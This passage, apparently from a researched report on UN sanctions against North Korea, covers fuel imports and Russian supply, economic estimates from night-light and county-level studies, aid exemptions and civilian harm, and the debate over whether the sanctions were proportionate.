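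Talmon and Dickmann-Peña go too far when they also argue that, without a notice, even the smuggled fuel was not formally "prohibited" and states had no duty to seize the ships that carried it. An unreported delivery at sea was illegal whatever the yearly total, because the Council allowed sales within the limit only if the seller's government reported them, and it had separately banned transfers to North Korean ships. The missing notice mattered more for declared sales, which China and Russia could legally continue.

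Germany's ambassador, who chaired the Committee, took the dispute to the full Council in November 2020 without success. The Committee eventually agreed on conversion rates for five products and one for unspecified mixtures, and it restated the earlier reports in barrels. NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate that can help squeeze North Korean nuke* said the agreement followed four years of uncertainty.

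### Unreported deliveries and Russian supply

Agreed rates could not help with deliveries that nobody reported. The Panel found that North Korea imported several times the yearly limit in the first nine months of 2020, according to Daily Sabah's *NKorea breaches petroleum sanctions cap, UN experts say*. Illegal deliveries fell sharply in 2021, but Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says* attributes this mainly to North Korea's own measures against COVID-19.

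Even so, fifty countries concluded that North Korea had imported at least 525,000 barrels that year, compared with an official total of just over 38,000 (NK Pro's *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*). China later declared 91,909 barrels for 2021, without figures for January and February (Asia News Network's *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied*). That still left most of the estimated imports unexplained. Fifty-five countries counted at least 87 tanker deliveries, carrying up to 1.5 million barrels, between January and mid-September 2023 (NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels*, 2024). China and Russia again disputed the figures.

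From 2024, Russia's own shipments became a much larger part of the problem. The day after the Panel closed, the White House said that Russia was shipping refined oil to North Korea from Port Vostochny, on its Pacific coast (Reuters' *U.S. White House*, 2024). Russia had sent more than 165,000 barrels in March alone, a third of the yearly limit (The Asia Business Daily's *Russia to Supply 500,000 Barrels of Refined Oil to North Korea*). American officials said Russia was supplying the oil in return for North Korean weapons.

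UNITED24 Media's *North Korea Receives 1.5 Million Barrels of Russian Oil* reports that Russia supplied more than 1.5 million barrels in 2024. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in the subject, but it relies on a Moscow Times report that cited Russian state media. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026) also describes record Russian shipments of food and fuel in 2024 and further growth in 2025. A seller that ships fuel openly from its own port does not need to hide transfers at sea, and Russia can veto any new measure against the trade.

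In the latest estimate, South Korea's National Intelligence Service judged that North Korea imported more than 3.5 million barrels of refined oil from China and Russia in 2025, over seven times the limit, The Korea Times reported in June 2026. Asia Today published the same figure, but both reports rely on the office of the lawmaker Yu Yong-weon, and neither explains how the agency reached it.

If the estimate is right, North Korea's imports of refined oil in 2025 exceeded even the abandoned limit of 2 million barrels and were more than three-quarters of what American officials thought it bought before the limits. If China also supplied 4 million barrels of crude, total oil imports were about 7.5 million barrels, or 88 percent of the earlier American estimate.

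## Measured effects on the North Korean economy

South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's total output fell by about 7 percent between 2016 and 2019, and that output from mines and factories fell by a far larger percentage. All such estimates are uncertain because North Korea publishes so little data. Figures for coal, clothing and oil shipments measure how much trade the country lost, but not how much poorer it became, because it might have found other work for its miners and seamstresses or other ways to pay for imports.

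### How economists measure a closed economy

*Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee, 2025) reviews the sources that researchers use in place of official statistics. The table lists the main ones.

| Source | How researchers use it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Trading partners' customs records | Count China's imports from North Korea as North Korea's exports | Omit smuggling and whatever a partner does not report |
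| Satellite images of night lights | Treat brighter areas as more active | Miss most farming and include floodlit monuments |
| Market prices | Collect them by phone from contacts inside the country | Cover few goods, and outsiders cannot check them |
| Refugee surveys | Ask about past work and income | Over 80 percent of refugees are women, and most come from near the Chinese border |
| State newspapers and laws | Look for the factories and policies that the government promotes | The government decides what to print |

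A finding is more reliable when it appears in several of these sources. Collecting prices is dangerous because North Korea can punish people with death for sending such information abroad.

The best-known estimates of total output come from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. It takes figures for physical production, such as tons of steel, partly from South Korean intelligence, and values them at South Korean prices. It then subtracts the cost of materials using South Korean ratios. This method probably works better for coal mines and steelworks than for market traders, whose output isn't counted in tons. This weakness matters because North Korean households earn about 70 percent of their income from market activity, according to several studies.

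Haggard and colleagues show that from 2000 to 2013 the bank's estimate of output per person stayed roughly flat, while an estimate based on night lights rose. If the bank missed the growth of the markets, it may also have missed some of their decline under sanctions.

### Trade and output from 2016 to 2019

The table combines figures from the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) and *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2019* (2020). The 2016 trade figures are calculated from the percentage changes the bank reported for 2017.

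| Year | Change in output | Exports | Imports | Trade deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.9% | $2.82 billion | $3.71 billion | $0.89 billion |
| 2017 | −3.5% | $1.77 billion | $3.78 billion | $2.01 billion |
| 2018 | −4.1% | $0.24 billion | $2.60 billion | $2.36 billion |
| 2019 | +0.4% | $0.28 billion | $2.97 billion | $2.69 billion |

Recorded exports fell by 90 percent in three years, but imports fell by only 20 percent. Output in 2019 was 7.1 percent lower than in 2016.

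The losses were largest in the industries that the Security Council had restricted. From 2016 to 2019, mining shrank by 27 percent and heavy industry by 23 percent, while services grew slightly. This pattern suggests that sanctions caused much of the decline. However, light industry, which includes clothing, shrank by less than 2 percent, although recorded textile exports had almost disappeared by 2018. Smuggling may explain part of this difference, or the Bank of Korea may have underestimated the fall in output.

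The result also depends on the starting year. Output grew unusually fast in 2016, after shrinking in 2015, and in 2019 it was only about 3.5 percent below its 2015 level. The bank blamed both drought and sanctions for the fall in 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea's economic contraction in 2018*. But farming, forestry and fishing together shrank by only 1.8 percent that year and made up less than a quarter of the economy, so they directly account for about 0.4 percentage points of the 4.1 percent fall.

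Critics disagree about whether the bank's figures are too high or too low. 38 North's *South Korea's Central Bank Report Exaggerates North Korea's Economic Growth* (2020) argues that the figures for 2019 are too favorable. Another 38 North article, *How North Korea's Extractive System Adapts to External Shocks*, objects more broadly that the bank counts everything the country produces, including what workers produce without full pay from the state. When export income fell, the government demanded more unpaid work and more "contributions" from households, so production held up better than people's earnings. The article estimates that household income fell by 25 percent between 2017 and 2019.

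This objection is plausible, but the 25 percent figure may be too high. The article assumes that households earn about 97 percent of their income in informal markets, whereas the share ranges from about half to 90 percent in the surveys that Haggard and colleagues review. If households depended less on markets, a decline in market activity would have reduced their income less.

### Measuring each county's exposure

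National output can fall for several reasons at once, so Kim and colleagues compared North Korea's 174 counties to isolate the effect of sanctions. If sanctions caused the decline, output should have fallen more in counties that made banned goods than in counties that did not.

North Korea publishes no figures on what each county produces, so Kim and colleagues used a list of 2,960 companies that a South Korean research institute had compiled from two state newspapers. They kept the factories and power plants that the newspapers had mentioned by 2015, before the new sanctions, and used the number of mentions since 2000 as a rough guide to size. An earlier study had found that factories with more mentions in the main party newspaper ran closer to capacity and gave workers larger rations. However, the newspapers may also favor factories that the leadership wants to promote.

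For each industry, Kim and colleagues then calculated what share of its exports from 2011 to 2015 consisted of goods that the Council later banned. The share was 99.7 percent for clothing and zero for furniture. A county's exposure is the weighted average of these shares:

exposure = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here *s* is the banned share of an industry's exports, and *w* is the industry's weight in the county. The weight is the sum of ln(1 + number of mentions) over the industry's factories in the county, divided by the same sum over all the county's factories. The logarithm keeps a few frequently mentioned factories from dominating the result.

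For example, suppose a county has one clothing factory with seven mentions and one furniture factory with a single mention.

| Industry | Mentions | ln(1 + mentions) | Weight (*w*) | Banned share (*s*) | *w* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 7 | 2.08 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.748 |
| Furniture | 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| County exposure | | | | | 0.748 |

The average exposure of the real counties was 0.55, and half of them were between 0.39 and 0.73.

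Kim and colleagues also built an index of exposure to the import restrictions, which measures how much each county's factories relied on banned inputs such as metals and machinery. North Korea has no public data on what its industries buy from one another, so the researchers used Chinese data from 2002. Both indexes leave out farms, services and mines, so the study does not measure the direct loss from the coal ban.

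### Results from night lights and market prices

The satellite passes over North Korea at about 1:30 a.m., when most of the light probably comes from factories with night shifts. Kim and colleagues compared each county's average brightness in 2013 and 2019. For every 10 percentage points of exposure to the export bans, brightness fell by an additional 2.9 log points, or just under 3 percent. By this estimate, the invented county above would end up about 19 percent darker than a similar county that made only furniture.

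Kim and colleagues found that, among Chinese counties with similar brightness and population density, a 1 percent change in light went with a change of about 0.42 percent in output. If the same relationship holds in North Korea, each 10 points of exposure reduced a county's output by about 1.2 percent, and output in the invented county fell by about 9 percent.

Several checks support the conclusion that the export bans caused the darkening. From 2013 to 2015, counties with high exposure followed the same trend as the others. They became brighter in 2016, perhaps because factories rushed to export before further bans, and darker from 2017. The effect remains when Pyongyang or the counties near China are left out. Adjusting for brightness in 2015 and other differences between counties shrinks the effect by about two-thirds, though it remains statistically significant, so its size is less certain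 than its direction.

The evidence on import restrictions is weaker. Counties that relied on banned inputs also became darker, but the effect is statistically significant only if the comparison starts in 2014 instead of 2013. Many of these counties specialized in heavy industry, which the government had been promoting before the sanctions. A change in that policy could also have made them darker.

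Market prices give clearer evidence that the import restrictions had an effect. Kim and colleagues bought quarterly prices for about 70 products in six cities from a South Korean company with contacts in North Korea. They compared prices in the two years before and after each product came under sanctions. Import-sanctioned goods became 38 percent more expensive relative to other goods, but this result is based on only eight products. Prices of export-sanctioned goods fell by about 4 percent, which could be due to chance.

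Kim and colleagues report that prices of import-sanctioned goods did not rise in Pyongyang, and suggest that the government may have diverted supplies there to protect the elite. But their estimates imply that prices rose about 17 percent in Pyongyang, compared with 43 percent in the other five cities. With so few products, the difference is not statistically significant, so these prices do not establish that the government favored the capital, though that is a reasonable explanation.

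### Modeled losses and a full embargo

Comparing counties cannot show how much the whole country lost, because it leaves out anything that affected every county. For example, a county that loses its export orders also buys less from counties that never exported. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model in which the counties trade with one another and with the rest of the world. In the model, the export bans reduce foreign demand for North Korean goods, the import restrictions make foreign goods more expensive, and workers cannot move to another county or industry. The researchers adjusted the model to match the effects they had found on night lights and prices.

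The results depend on the size of North Korea's trade deficit. A larger deficit lets the country keep importing materials while its exports fall, but it has to find a way to pay for the difference.

| Scenario | Manufacturing output | Real income |
|---|---|---|
| Export bans only, deficit as in 2018 | −6.4% | −7.7% |
| Export and import sanctions, deficit as in 2018 | −12.9% | −15.3% |
| Export and import sanctions, deficit at its level before 2016 | −18.6% | −21.5% |
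| Export and import sanctions, no deficit | −22.0% | −24.4% |
| Ban on all trade | −43.7% | −55.9% |

The second row gives the estimate of what actually happened. The working paper's introduction gives the income loss as 15.9 percent, but its results table and the published version's abstract give 15.3 percent. "Real income" here means price-adjusted earnings in manufacturing, so the figure does not apply to farmers, traders or the population as a whole.

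The modeled 12.9 percent fall in manufacturing is smaller than the Bank of Korea's estimate of 16.3 percent for 2017 to 2019, which may include the effects of other problems. Factories and power plants made up about a quarter of the economy in 2016, so a 12.9 percent loss would reduce total output by about 3 percent. Mining made up an eighth, and its 27 percent decline would reduce total output by roughly another 3 percent. Together these losses are close to the 7 percent fall the bank estimated.

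But the model predicts individual counties poorly. Where it predicted that one county's output would fall by 10 percent more than another's, night lights indicated an average difference of less than 2 percent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be wrong in some respects, although errors in the newspaper data could also explain part of the mismatch. The government may also have helped factories pay for scarce materials. When Kim and colleagues added such subsidies to the model, the loss of output shrank to 9.6 percent, but the loss of after-tax income grew to 16.5 percent because households had to pay for the subsidies.

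A full embargo would leave North Korea with no trade deficit, so the fairest comparison is with the fourth row. Banning all remaining trade would roughly double the loss of output, from 22.0 to 43.7 percent. In the model, importers can fairly easily replace one foreign product with another, but North Korean products are poor substitutes for foreign ones. The damage therefore grows faster as the last foreign supplies disappear. By continuing to allow many civilian imports, the Council avoided much of this additional damage. The embargo figure is the least certain in the table because no data cover a full embargo and the estimate does not account for smuggling.

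### Effects on the capital and the border cities

The earlier sanctions had affected North Korea's regions differently. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (Lee 2016), a working paper that became a journal article in 2018, studies night lights from 1992 to 2013. It measures the severity of sanctions with an index that rises by one when governments impose a new type of restriction and falls by one when they ease one.

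Each additional sanction widened the gap in brightness between Pyongyang and the rest of the country by 1.9 percent, equivalent to about 0.6 percent of output. Manufacturing cities gained 1 percent relative to other areas, and Sinuiju, the main trading city on the Chinese border, gained more than 10 percent. The traditional ports became darker. These are relative changes, so Pyongyang may have grown or just declined less than other places. Lee argues that the ruling elite directed resources to the capital, and that trade moved toward China because China did not enforce the sanctions.

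China's enforcement in 2017 removed much of the border cities' advantage. A 2021 study by Kim Daul, described in Moon's *Dark North Korea*, found that average brightness was about 5.4 percent a year lower after the 2017 sanctions. Areas with large markets or good access to trading hubs had been brighter than others, but this difference disappeared under the new sanctions. The study suggests that the damage spread well beyond the industries that made banned goods. However, because it compares the country before and after 2017, it cannot separate the effects of sanctions from those of other national problems as well as Kim and colleagues' comparison of counties can.

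### Why rice prices and the won held steady

The North Korean won did not fall at first, even though the country had lost 90 percent of its exports. Such a loss normally weakens a currency because importers have to compete for fewer dollars. Jones reports in *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* that rice cost about 4,000 won a kilogram for most of a decade, and that a dollar still cost only about 8,000 won at the end of the COVID-19 pandemic.

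One reason was that the government had become cautious about printing money. In November 2009 it made people exchange their old won for new ones at 100 to 1 and limited how much each household could exchange. This wiped out many people's savings, and prices rose sharply for the next three years. Haggard and colleagues think the government learned from this. From about 2013 it printed less money and let people make some use of Chinese yuan and American dollars. Prices then stayed fairly stable until 2019.

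The sanctions also did not restrict food imports, and Kim and colleagues found little change in the prices of unsanctioned goods. North Korea could keep importing food as long as it could pay for its growing trade deficit, probably from savings and from income that does not appear in customs records. The import restrictions may even have supported the won, because recorded machinery imports fell by 97 percent in 2018 and importers needed fewer dollars for machines.

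Stable prices are therefore weak evidence that the sanctions did little harm. People who lose their income buy less, which also holds prices down.

### Separating sanctions from the border closure

When North Korea closed its border in January 2020, it cut off most of the trade that the sanctions still allowed. The Bank of Korea (2021) estimates that output fell by 4.5 percent in 2020, more than in 2017 or 2018.

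The simplest way to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the pandemic border closure is to use data that end in 2019, as Kim and colleagues did. Exports had already fallen by 90 percent by then, so the closure cannot explain that loss. Imports had recovered to almost $3 billion in 2019, so the closure is the more likely cause of later shortages of permitted goods. North Korean market prices had tended to follow Chinese prices over the long term, but the pandemic ended that pattern, according to a 2024 study that Haggard and colleagues cite.

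After 2020 the effects of sanctions are much harder to separate from those of the border closure. A factory might have stopped because the Council had banned the spare part it needed or because no trains were crossing the border. In January 2021 Kim Jong Un admitted that his economic plan for 2016 to 2020 had failed and blamed "external factors". Kim and colleagues take him to mean the sanctions, but by then the border had been closed for almost a year. The data also became worse, as international aid agencies could no longer survey the country and price reports from different groups began to disagree more often.

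### Recovery and a falling currency

The economy shrank by another 0.2 percent in 2022, then grew by 3.1 percent in 2023 and 3.7 percent in 2024, according to Bank of Korea estimates in The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025). It grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and a bank official said output had passed its 2017 level, as reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

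Passing the 2017 level is a modest achievement, since output that year was already 3.5 percent lower than in 2016. The economy grew by an average of about 1.2 percent a year from 2012 to 2016. If growth had continued at that rate from 2017, output in 2025 would have been about 10 percent higher than in 2017.

The growth came largely from Russia's war against Ukraine. Heavy industry grew 10.7 percent in 2024, the most since the Bank of Korea began its estimates, as factories made weapons for Russia. It grew another 7.8 percent in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*. Trade with China and a government program to build factories in rural areas also helped.

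The exports that the Council banned have not recovered in official records. Recorded exports were $470 million in 2025, about a sixth of their 2016 value, and imports were $2.66 billion. North Korea's trade with China was still about half its 2014 peak, according to Jones in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*. Jones also doubts that the growth raised living standards much. Artillery shells count toward output, but they benefit ordinary people only if the government spends some of the proceeds on them.

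At the same time, the won lost about three-quarters of its value against the dollar between May 2024 and May 2026, and the price of rice rose to 5.2 times its earlier level. By December 2026, a dollar cost more than 60,000 won and a 20-kilogram sack of rice cost about 820,000 won, according to the South Korean newspaper Edaily (2026). That is about 41,000 won a kilogram, ten times the price during the stable years.

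The main cause appears to be the government's own wage policy. Edaily reports that the government has raised state workers' pay about twentyfold and printed money to cover the cost. Lim Song, an economist at the Bank of Korea, also blames the wage increases for the rise in rice prices (Chung 2026, *North Korean wage hike driving elevated rice prices, won devaluation*). Jones adds that stricter controls on foreign currency have made dollars harder to obtain. Sanctions may contribute to the dollar shortage by limiting export earnings, but the won held steady in 2018 and 2019, when recorded exports were even lower than in 2025.

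## Costs to civilians and aid work

The UN Security Council stated in each of its main resolutions on North Korea since 2009 that it did not intend the sanctions to harm civilians. In paragraph 25 of resolution 2397, the Council added that it did not mean to restrict food aid, humanitarian assistance or any economic activity it had not banned. It also provided for exemptions for aid work, but these came slowly at first and did not help North Koreans who lost their jobs when an export industry closed.

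### Exemptions for aid work

The 1718 Committee can exempt any activity from the sanctions, case by case, if this helps aid organizations work in North Korea or serves another purpose consistent with the resolutions. Any one member can hold up a request.

In August 2018 the Committee published guidance on how to apply for exemptions. Korea Peace Now, a women's campaign to end the Korean War formally, commissioned *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (Féron, Fortier and colleagues, 2019), which describes how the system worked in practice. Some of those who wrote it had run aid programs in the country. It reports that an exemption lasted six months, that agencies had to ship the goods together, and that a change of supplier, route, quantity or specification could invalidate the exemption. Yet most programs needed nine to twelve months to raise money, order the goods,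 have them made and tested, and deliver them. In November 2020 the Committee extended the usual period to nine months, the least that most programs needed.

The guidance covered only international and nongovernmental organizations, although a government could apply on their behalf. A North Korean cooperative farm that wanted Chinese equipment for a water project could not apply. The Committee could have been more generous, since paragraph 25 also allows exemptions for "any other purpose consistent with the objectives" of the resolutions.

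In December 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. Aid agencies that qualify no longer need permission to pay a listed organization if the payment is necessary to deliver aid. But the resolution covers only asset freezes, so agencies still need an exemption from the machinery ban to send a water pump to North Korea. Banks can also still refuse to transfer the money for it.

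### Metal parts and bank transfers

Aid agencies needed many more exemptions after the machinery and metals ban of December 2017. The UN Panel of Experts later listed goods for health care, farming and water supply that agencies could no longer send without one. The list included ambulances, sterilizers, syringes, X-ray machines, water filters, irrigation equipment, prefabricated greenhouses, and even screws and staples.

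Some of these goods were not clearly banned. Customs offices class syringes and X-ray machines under HS code 90, which is not among the codes in resolution 2397. Féron and colleagues conclude from the list that officials treated any item with a metal part as banned. A cautious customs officer could therefore stop a shipment that the codes did not cover.

Banks were even more cautious. They could legally handle money for permitted aid, but a bank earns very little from a charity's transfer and could lose access to the American financial system if it made a mistake. Many therefore refused any payment connected with North Korea. The channel that UN agencies used to send money into the country collapsed in September 2017. Fida, a Finnish charity, ended its work there in 2019 and said the financial sanctions had made the work "impossible".

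In resolution 2321, the UN Security Council ordered states to close their banks' offices and accounts in North Korea, but let its sanctions committee exempt those that aid agencies or embassies needed. Banks could still refuse to run an exempted account.

### Equipment for a children's clinic

The Pyongyang Spine Rehabilitation Center shows how these obstacles combined. Ignis Community, a charity that has worked in North Korea since 2008, developed the center to treat children with cerebral palsy, autism and other developmental disabilities. It has room for 450 outpatients a day and 40 inpatients.

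The center's equipment contained metal, so after resolution 2397 Ignis had to apply to the Committee before shipping it. In 2018 the Committee took an average of 99 days to approve a request, and more than five months in the slowest case. After approval, Ignis would have six months to pay its suppliers, get the goods across the Chinese border and deliver them. In February 2017 its bank had asked it to close its accounts, and sellers and border officials were reluctant to handle anything for North Korea. By October 2019 the building was finished but not yet open, and doctors were treating some of the children elsewhere in the same hospital.

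Féron and colleagues blame the sanctions for a delay that began in 2016, but the Council did not ban metal goods until the end of 2017, so that ban cannot explain the first year or more of the delay. Joy Yoon, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded Ignis, so the account has firsthand detail but is less independent.

### An estimate of deaths in 2018

Féron and colleagues estimate that delays and funding gaps in UN aid programs led to 3,968 deaths in 2018. Kee Park, who co-wrote the study, had explained the method two months earlier with two other researchers in *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (38 North, 2019).

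They compared the number of people that UN agencies had planned to help in 2018 with the number they reached. For each program, they then calculated:

preventable deaths = people not reached × risk of death without the aid × share of those deaths the aid would prevent

The UN had planned to supply emergency kits for 341,500 pregnant women but reached only 3,750. Earlier studies had found that such kits reduce deaths among mothers by 32.2 percent. The researchers estimated that kits would have prevented 72 deaths among the other 337,750 women, which implies a risk without the kits of about 66 deaths per 100,000 births.

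| Program | People not reached | Preventable deaths | Deaths tied to delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of severe malnutrition | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
| Vitamin A | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water and sanitation | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency kits for childbirth | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
| Total | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

To separate deaths due to delays from deaths due to lack of money, the researchers assumed that each program ran at half capacity during the 99 days it waited for an exemption. Half of 99/365 is about 13.6 percent, and that share of the deaths is roughly the 535 in the last column. The researchers attributed the other 87 percent to funding gaps. The UN had asked for $111 million for North Korea in 2018 and received $27.2 million.

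Only the 535 deaths are therefore tied directly to the exemption process. The rest can be attributed to sanctions only if sanctions caused donors to give less. That is likely in some cases, and 38 North mentions American diplomatic pressure on donors. But Open Nuclear Network's *The Impact of Sanctions on Humanitarian Assistance to the DPRK* finds no direct correlation between UN sanctions and the amount of aid from 1995 to 2023. Donors also had other crises to pay for and had grown tired of this one.

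The total also depends heavily on a few assumptions. More than 40 percent of the deaths come from assuming that a third of 5,000 malnourished children died for want of treatment. The figure for childbirth assumes that every woman in the UN's plan would have benefited from a kit, though Féron and colleagues themselves call the country's maternity care excellent. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out most people over five, programs run by private charities, and any effect of sanctions on North Korea's own hospitals.

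38 North calls the death estimate a minimum, but says it was meant to change how people think about sanctions "rather than provide a definitive and accurate death count". Féron and colleagues present the same figure with "reasonable certainty", which is too strong. The 38 North article also says 265,000 people missed out on water and sanitation aid. That is probably the number who received it, since 265,000 plus the 91,891 in the table is exactly the UN's target.

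The average wait for approval fell to 15 days in 2019. Under the same method, with the same programs and assumptions, a wait that short would have led to about 80 deaths instead of 535, which suggests that faster approvals mattered.

### Food and health

Aid programs reach only part of the population, and most North Koreans depend on the country's own farms and clinics. In 2019 the UN's food agencies estimated that 10 million people, about 40 percent of the population, urgently needed food aid. The 2018 harvest was 4.95 million tons, 9 percent less than in 2017 and 16 percent less than in 2016.

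The agencies attributed part of the problem to an "unintended impact of sanctions". Farmers did not have enough diesel, electricity or pumps to water their fields during droughts and heatwaves. People and animals took over work that tractors had done, so farms planted less land and lost more of the crop after the harvest.

These shortages were not new, however. North Korea's oil consumption had fallen from 3.8 million tons in 1991 to 0.75 million in 2017, before the strictest fuel limit began. Almost half of the fall in the harvest from 2016 to 2018 had also happened by 2017. The sanctions probably made a poor farming system worse and less able to cope with bad weather, but the harvest figures do not show how much of the loss was due to sanctions.

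The sanctions' effect on health is also uncertain. The UN reported in 2019 that about 9 million people had limited access to good health care and that many clinics lacked basic equipment, medicines, and reliable water and power. Fuel shortages kept some patients from reaching a hospital. Yet children's health had been improving under the earlier, targeted sanctions. The share of children too short for their age, a sign of long-term malnutrition, fell from 28 percent in 2012 to 19 percent in 2017. North Korea's border closure in 2020 ended the surveys that could have shown whether the later sanctions reversed this progress.

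### Women in factories and markets

The textile ban mainly affected women. In North Korea's 2008 census, the latest available to Féron and colleagues, women made up 82 percent of workers in textiles and clothing and 89 percent of workers in retail, which lost business when families had less money to spend.

The government expects men to stay in state jobs, even when these pay almost nothing, so many families live on what women earn in the markets. In a survey that asked refugees about the years 2006 to 2011, 37 percent of men but only 4 percent of women said they had obtained food through their workplace or state rations. A fall in market trade therefore threatens the income that buys most of a household's food.

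Féron and colleagues describe a shoe factory in Rason, in the northeast, that Ignis helped set up in 2008. The factory once employed more than 140 people, mostly women, and supplied over 90,000 pairs of winter boots for North Korean children. By 2019 it had 46 workers, half of them women. One worker was supporting his whole family because his two daughters had lost their jobs at fishing companies after the seafood ban.

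The daughters' case is a clear effect of UN sanctions, but the factory's decline is harder to explain. Ignis blames the sanctions for the factory's loss of export orders in 2011, but the Council never banned shoe exports. The loss more likely came from cautious customers or the American ban on North Korean imports, tightened that year. The factory later suffered because North Koreans had less to spend and it could no longer import materials.

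According to the study, sanctions also increase domestic violence, trafficking and prostitution. This is plausible, since women with less income have fewer ways to protect themselves, but the argument relies heavily on research about other countries.

### Do UN sanctions shorten lives?

Researchers can look across many countries for an effect on death rates that is too hard to measure in North Korea alone. Two of the most careful studies of this kind have conflicting findings on UN sanctions: *Sanctioned to Death* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2019; published in a journal in 2021) and *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025).

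| | Gutmann and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 98 poorer and newly industrialized countries, 1977–2012 | 152 countries, 1971–2021 |
| Outcome | Life expectancy of men and women | Death rates in seven age groups |
| UN sanctions | 1.2 years less for men, 1.4 for women | No significant effect |
| Other sanctions | American: 0.4 years less for men, 0.5 for women | Unilateral: about 564,000 deaths a year, 2012–2021 |

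Sanctioned countries tend to be poorer and more violent than others even before sanctions, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the harm. Both studies therefore give more weight to unsanctioned countries that resemble the sanctioned ones in income, conflict and other respects.

Gutmann and colleagues expect UN sanctions to do more damage than American ones because more countries take part, which leaves the target fewer ways around them. Rodríguez and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that the UN designs its sanctions more carefully to spare civilians, while the United States can use the dollar to frighten banks and companies everywhere out of dealing with the target. They add that their result does not rule out a substantial effect of UN sanctions.

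The disagreement may have more to do with the data. Gutmann and colleagues had only 64 cases of UN sanctions, counting each year in each country separately, and 46 of these involved mild measures such as arms embargoes and travel bans. They found no significant difference between mild and harsher UN sanctions. It would be surprising if an arms embargo did as much harm as a ban on trade, although they point out that arms embargoes can also block parts for medical equipment. Their estimate may partly reflect harm from the wars and failing governments that led the Council to act. They found no such effect from threats of sanctions alone, but UN threats were too rare to test separately.

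Neither result applies directly to North Korea. Gutmann and colleagues did not include it in their sample, and only one of their 64 cases was a comprehensive embargo. Rodríguez and colleagues count American or European sanctions as unilateral only if the UN has none on the same country, so their large estimate does not cover American sanctions on North Korea since 2006.

National death rates may also be a poor early sign of harm. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) notes that life expectancy in Iran shows no clear break when sanctions changed, although patients repeatedly had trouble finding and paying for medicine. He recommends tracking shortages, delayed purchases and interrupted treatment instead. The late shipments and refused bank transfers in North Korea were warnings of this kind.

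### Were the sanctions proportionate?

Hazel Smith, a Korea specialist at SOAS in London, argued in 2020 that the broad sanctions were unethical. She accepted that the Council had a just cause in opposing North Korea's nuclear weapons, and judged its methods by standards from the ethics of war. In her view, the sanctions were never likely to make North Korea disarm, and from 2016 they did not distinguish between the military and civilian economy. She also considered them disproportionate. She held that the fuel limits contributed significantly to the poor harvest of 2018, after which the country could no longer feed about a third of its people. She found no evidence that American or UN officials had estimated the likely harm to civilians beforehand.

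Smith's argument is more about the risk to civilians than about proven deaths. She acknowledged that there was too little evidence to show how the fuel limits had affected people's health, and that food aid from China and Russia had prevented a disaster in 2019. China alone probably gave a million tons of grain, enough to feed a fifth of the population for a year. These facts do not refute her argument, because exposing millions of people to hunger can be wrong even if someone else then feeds them, but they make the harm harder to weigh against the aim of the sanctions.

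In a later article, *North Korea Sanctions and the Fungibility Problem*, Smith (2021) answered the claim that the Council had to restrict fuel because the army could use it. She noted that diesel cannot replace rocket fuel and that earlier rules had already banned military fuel. Coal, which North Korea has in abundance, cannot replace oil in tractors or in making fertilizer and pesticides. About a third of the army's refined oil went to trucks that also carried civilian goods. She is right that the limits were a poor way to stop rocket launches, though an army needs diesel for many other purposes.

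Smith also compared the limits to acts that the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids in war, such as destroying crops and irrigation works. The comparison has moral force but is legally weak. The rule covers only acts in armed conflict whose specific purpose is to deny people food, and the Council's stated purpose was to stop the weapons program. Smith noted that no similar rule exists for peacetime.

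The main reply is that North Korea's government chose weapons over food. In resolution 2397, the Council condemned it for spending scarce resources on missiles while 41 percent of its people were undernourished. Smith had proposed in an earlier article that the Council suspend the oil and energy sanctions until it had studied their effect on food. In Smith and Kelly (2020), James Kelly, a former American assistant secretary of state, called her analysis incomplete and pointed out that the Council had acted after serious deliberation, in response to increasingly destructive nuclear tests.

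Smith's own figures give this reply some support. She valued the million tons of Chinese grain at about $320 million, roughly an eighth of what North Korea spent on recorded imports in 2018. The sanctions allowed it to buy food, so the government could probably have paid for much of what was missing.

Yet the Council knew what kind of government it was dealing with. If it expected North Korea's leaders to protect the weapons program and let others go short, it could also foresee who would suffer from the sanctions. Smith accepts that the government has the main responsibility for its people but argues that other states still have responsibilities to them. Her case is strongest for goods such as wheelchairs, syringes and water filters, which patients badly need and which are of little use to a missile program. The UN Panel recommended a list of low-risk aid goods that would need no exemption.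 This would have spared civilians some harm while barely reducing the pressure on the government.

The North Korean government's share of the blame grew in January 2020, when it closed the border. Even aid exempted from sanctions could not reach patients if the government would not let it in. By 2021, hunger was reported in some areas, but Smith noted that nobody could verify the reports.

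## Effects on the weapons program and the negotiations

The sanctions did not achieve their purpose of making North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, which makes the harm to civilians harder to justify. It is hard to tell whether they slowed the program. But in February 2019 North Korea offered to close nuclear facilities in return for relief from the sectoral sanctions, which is the best evidence that those sanctions hurt the government. The United States refused the offer, and the talks broke down within the year.

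### Success rates of UN sanctions

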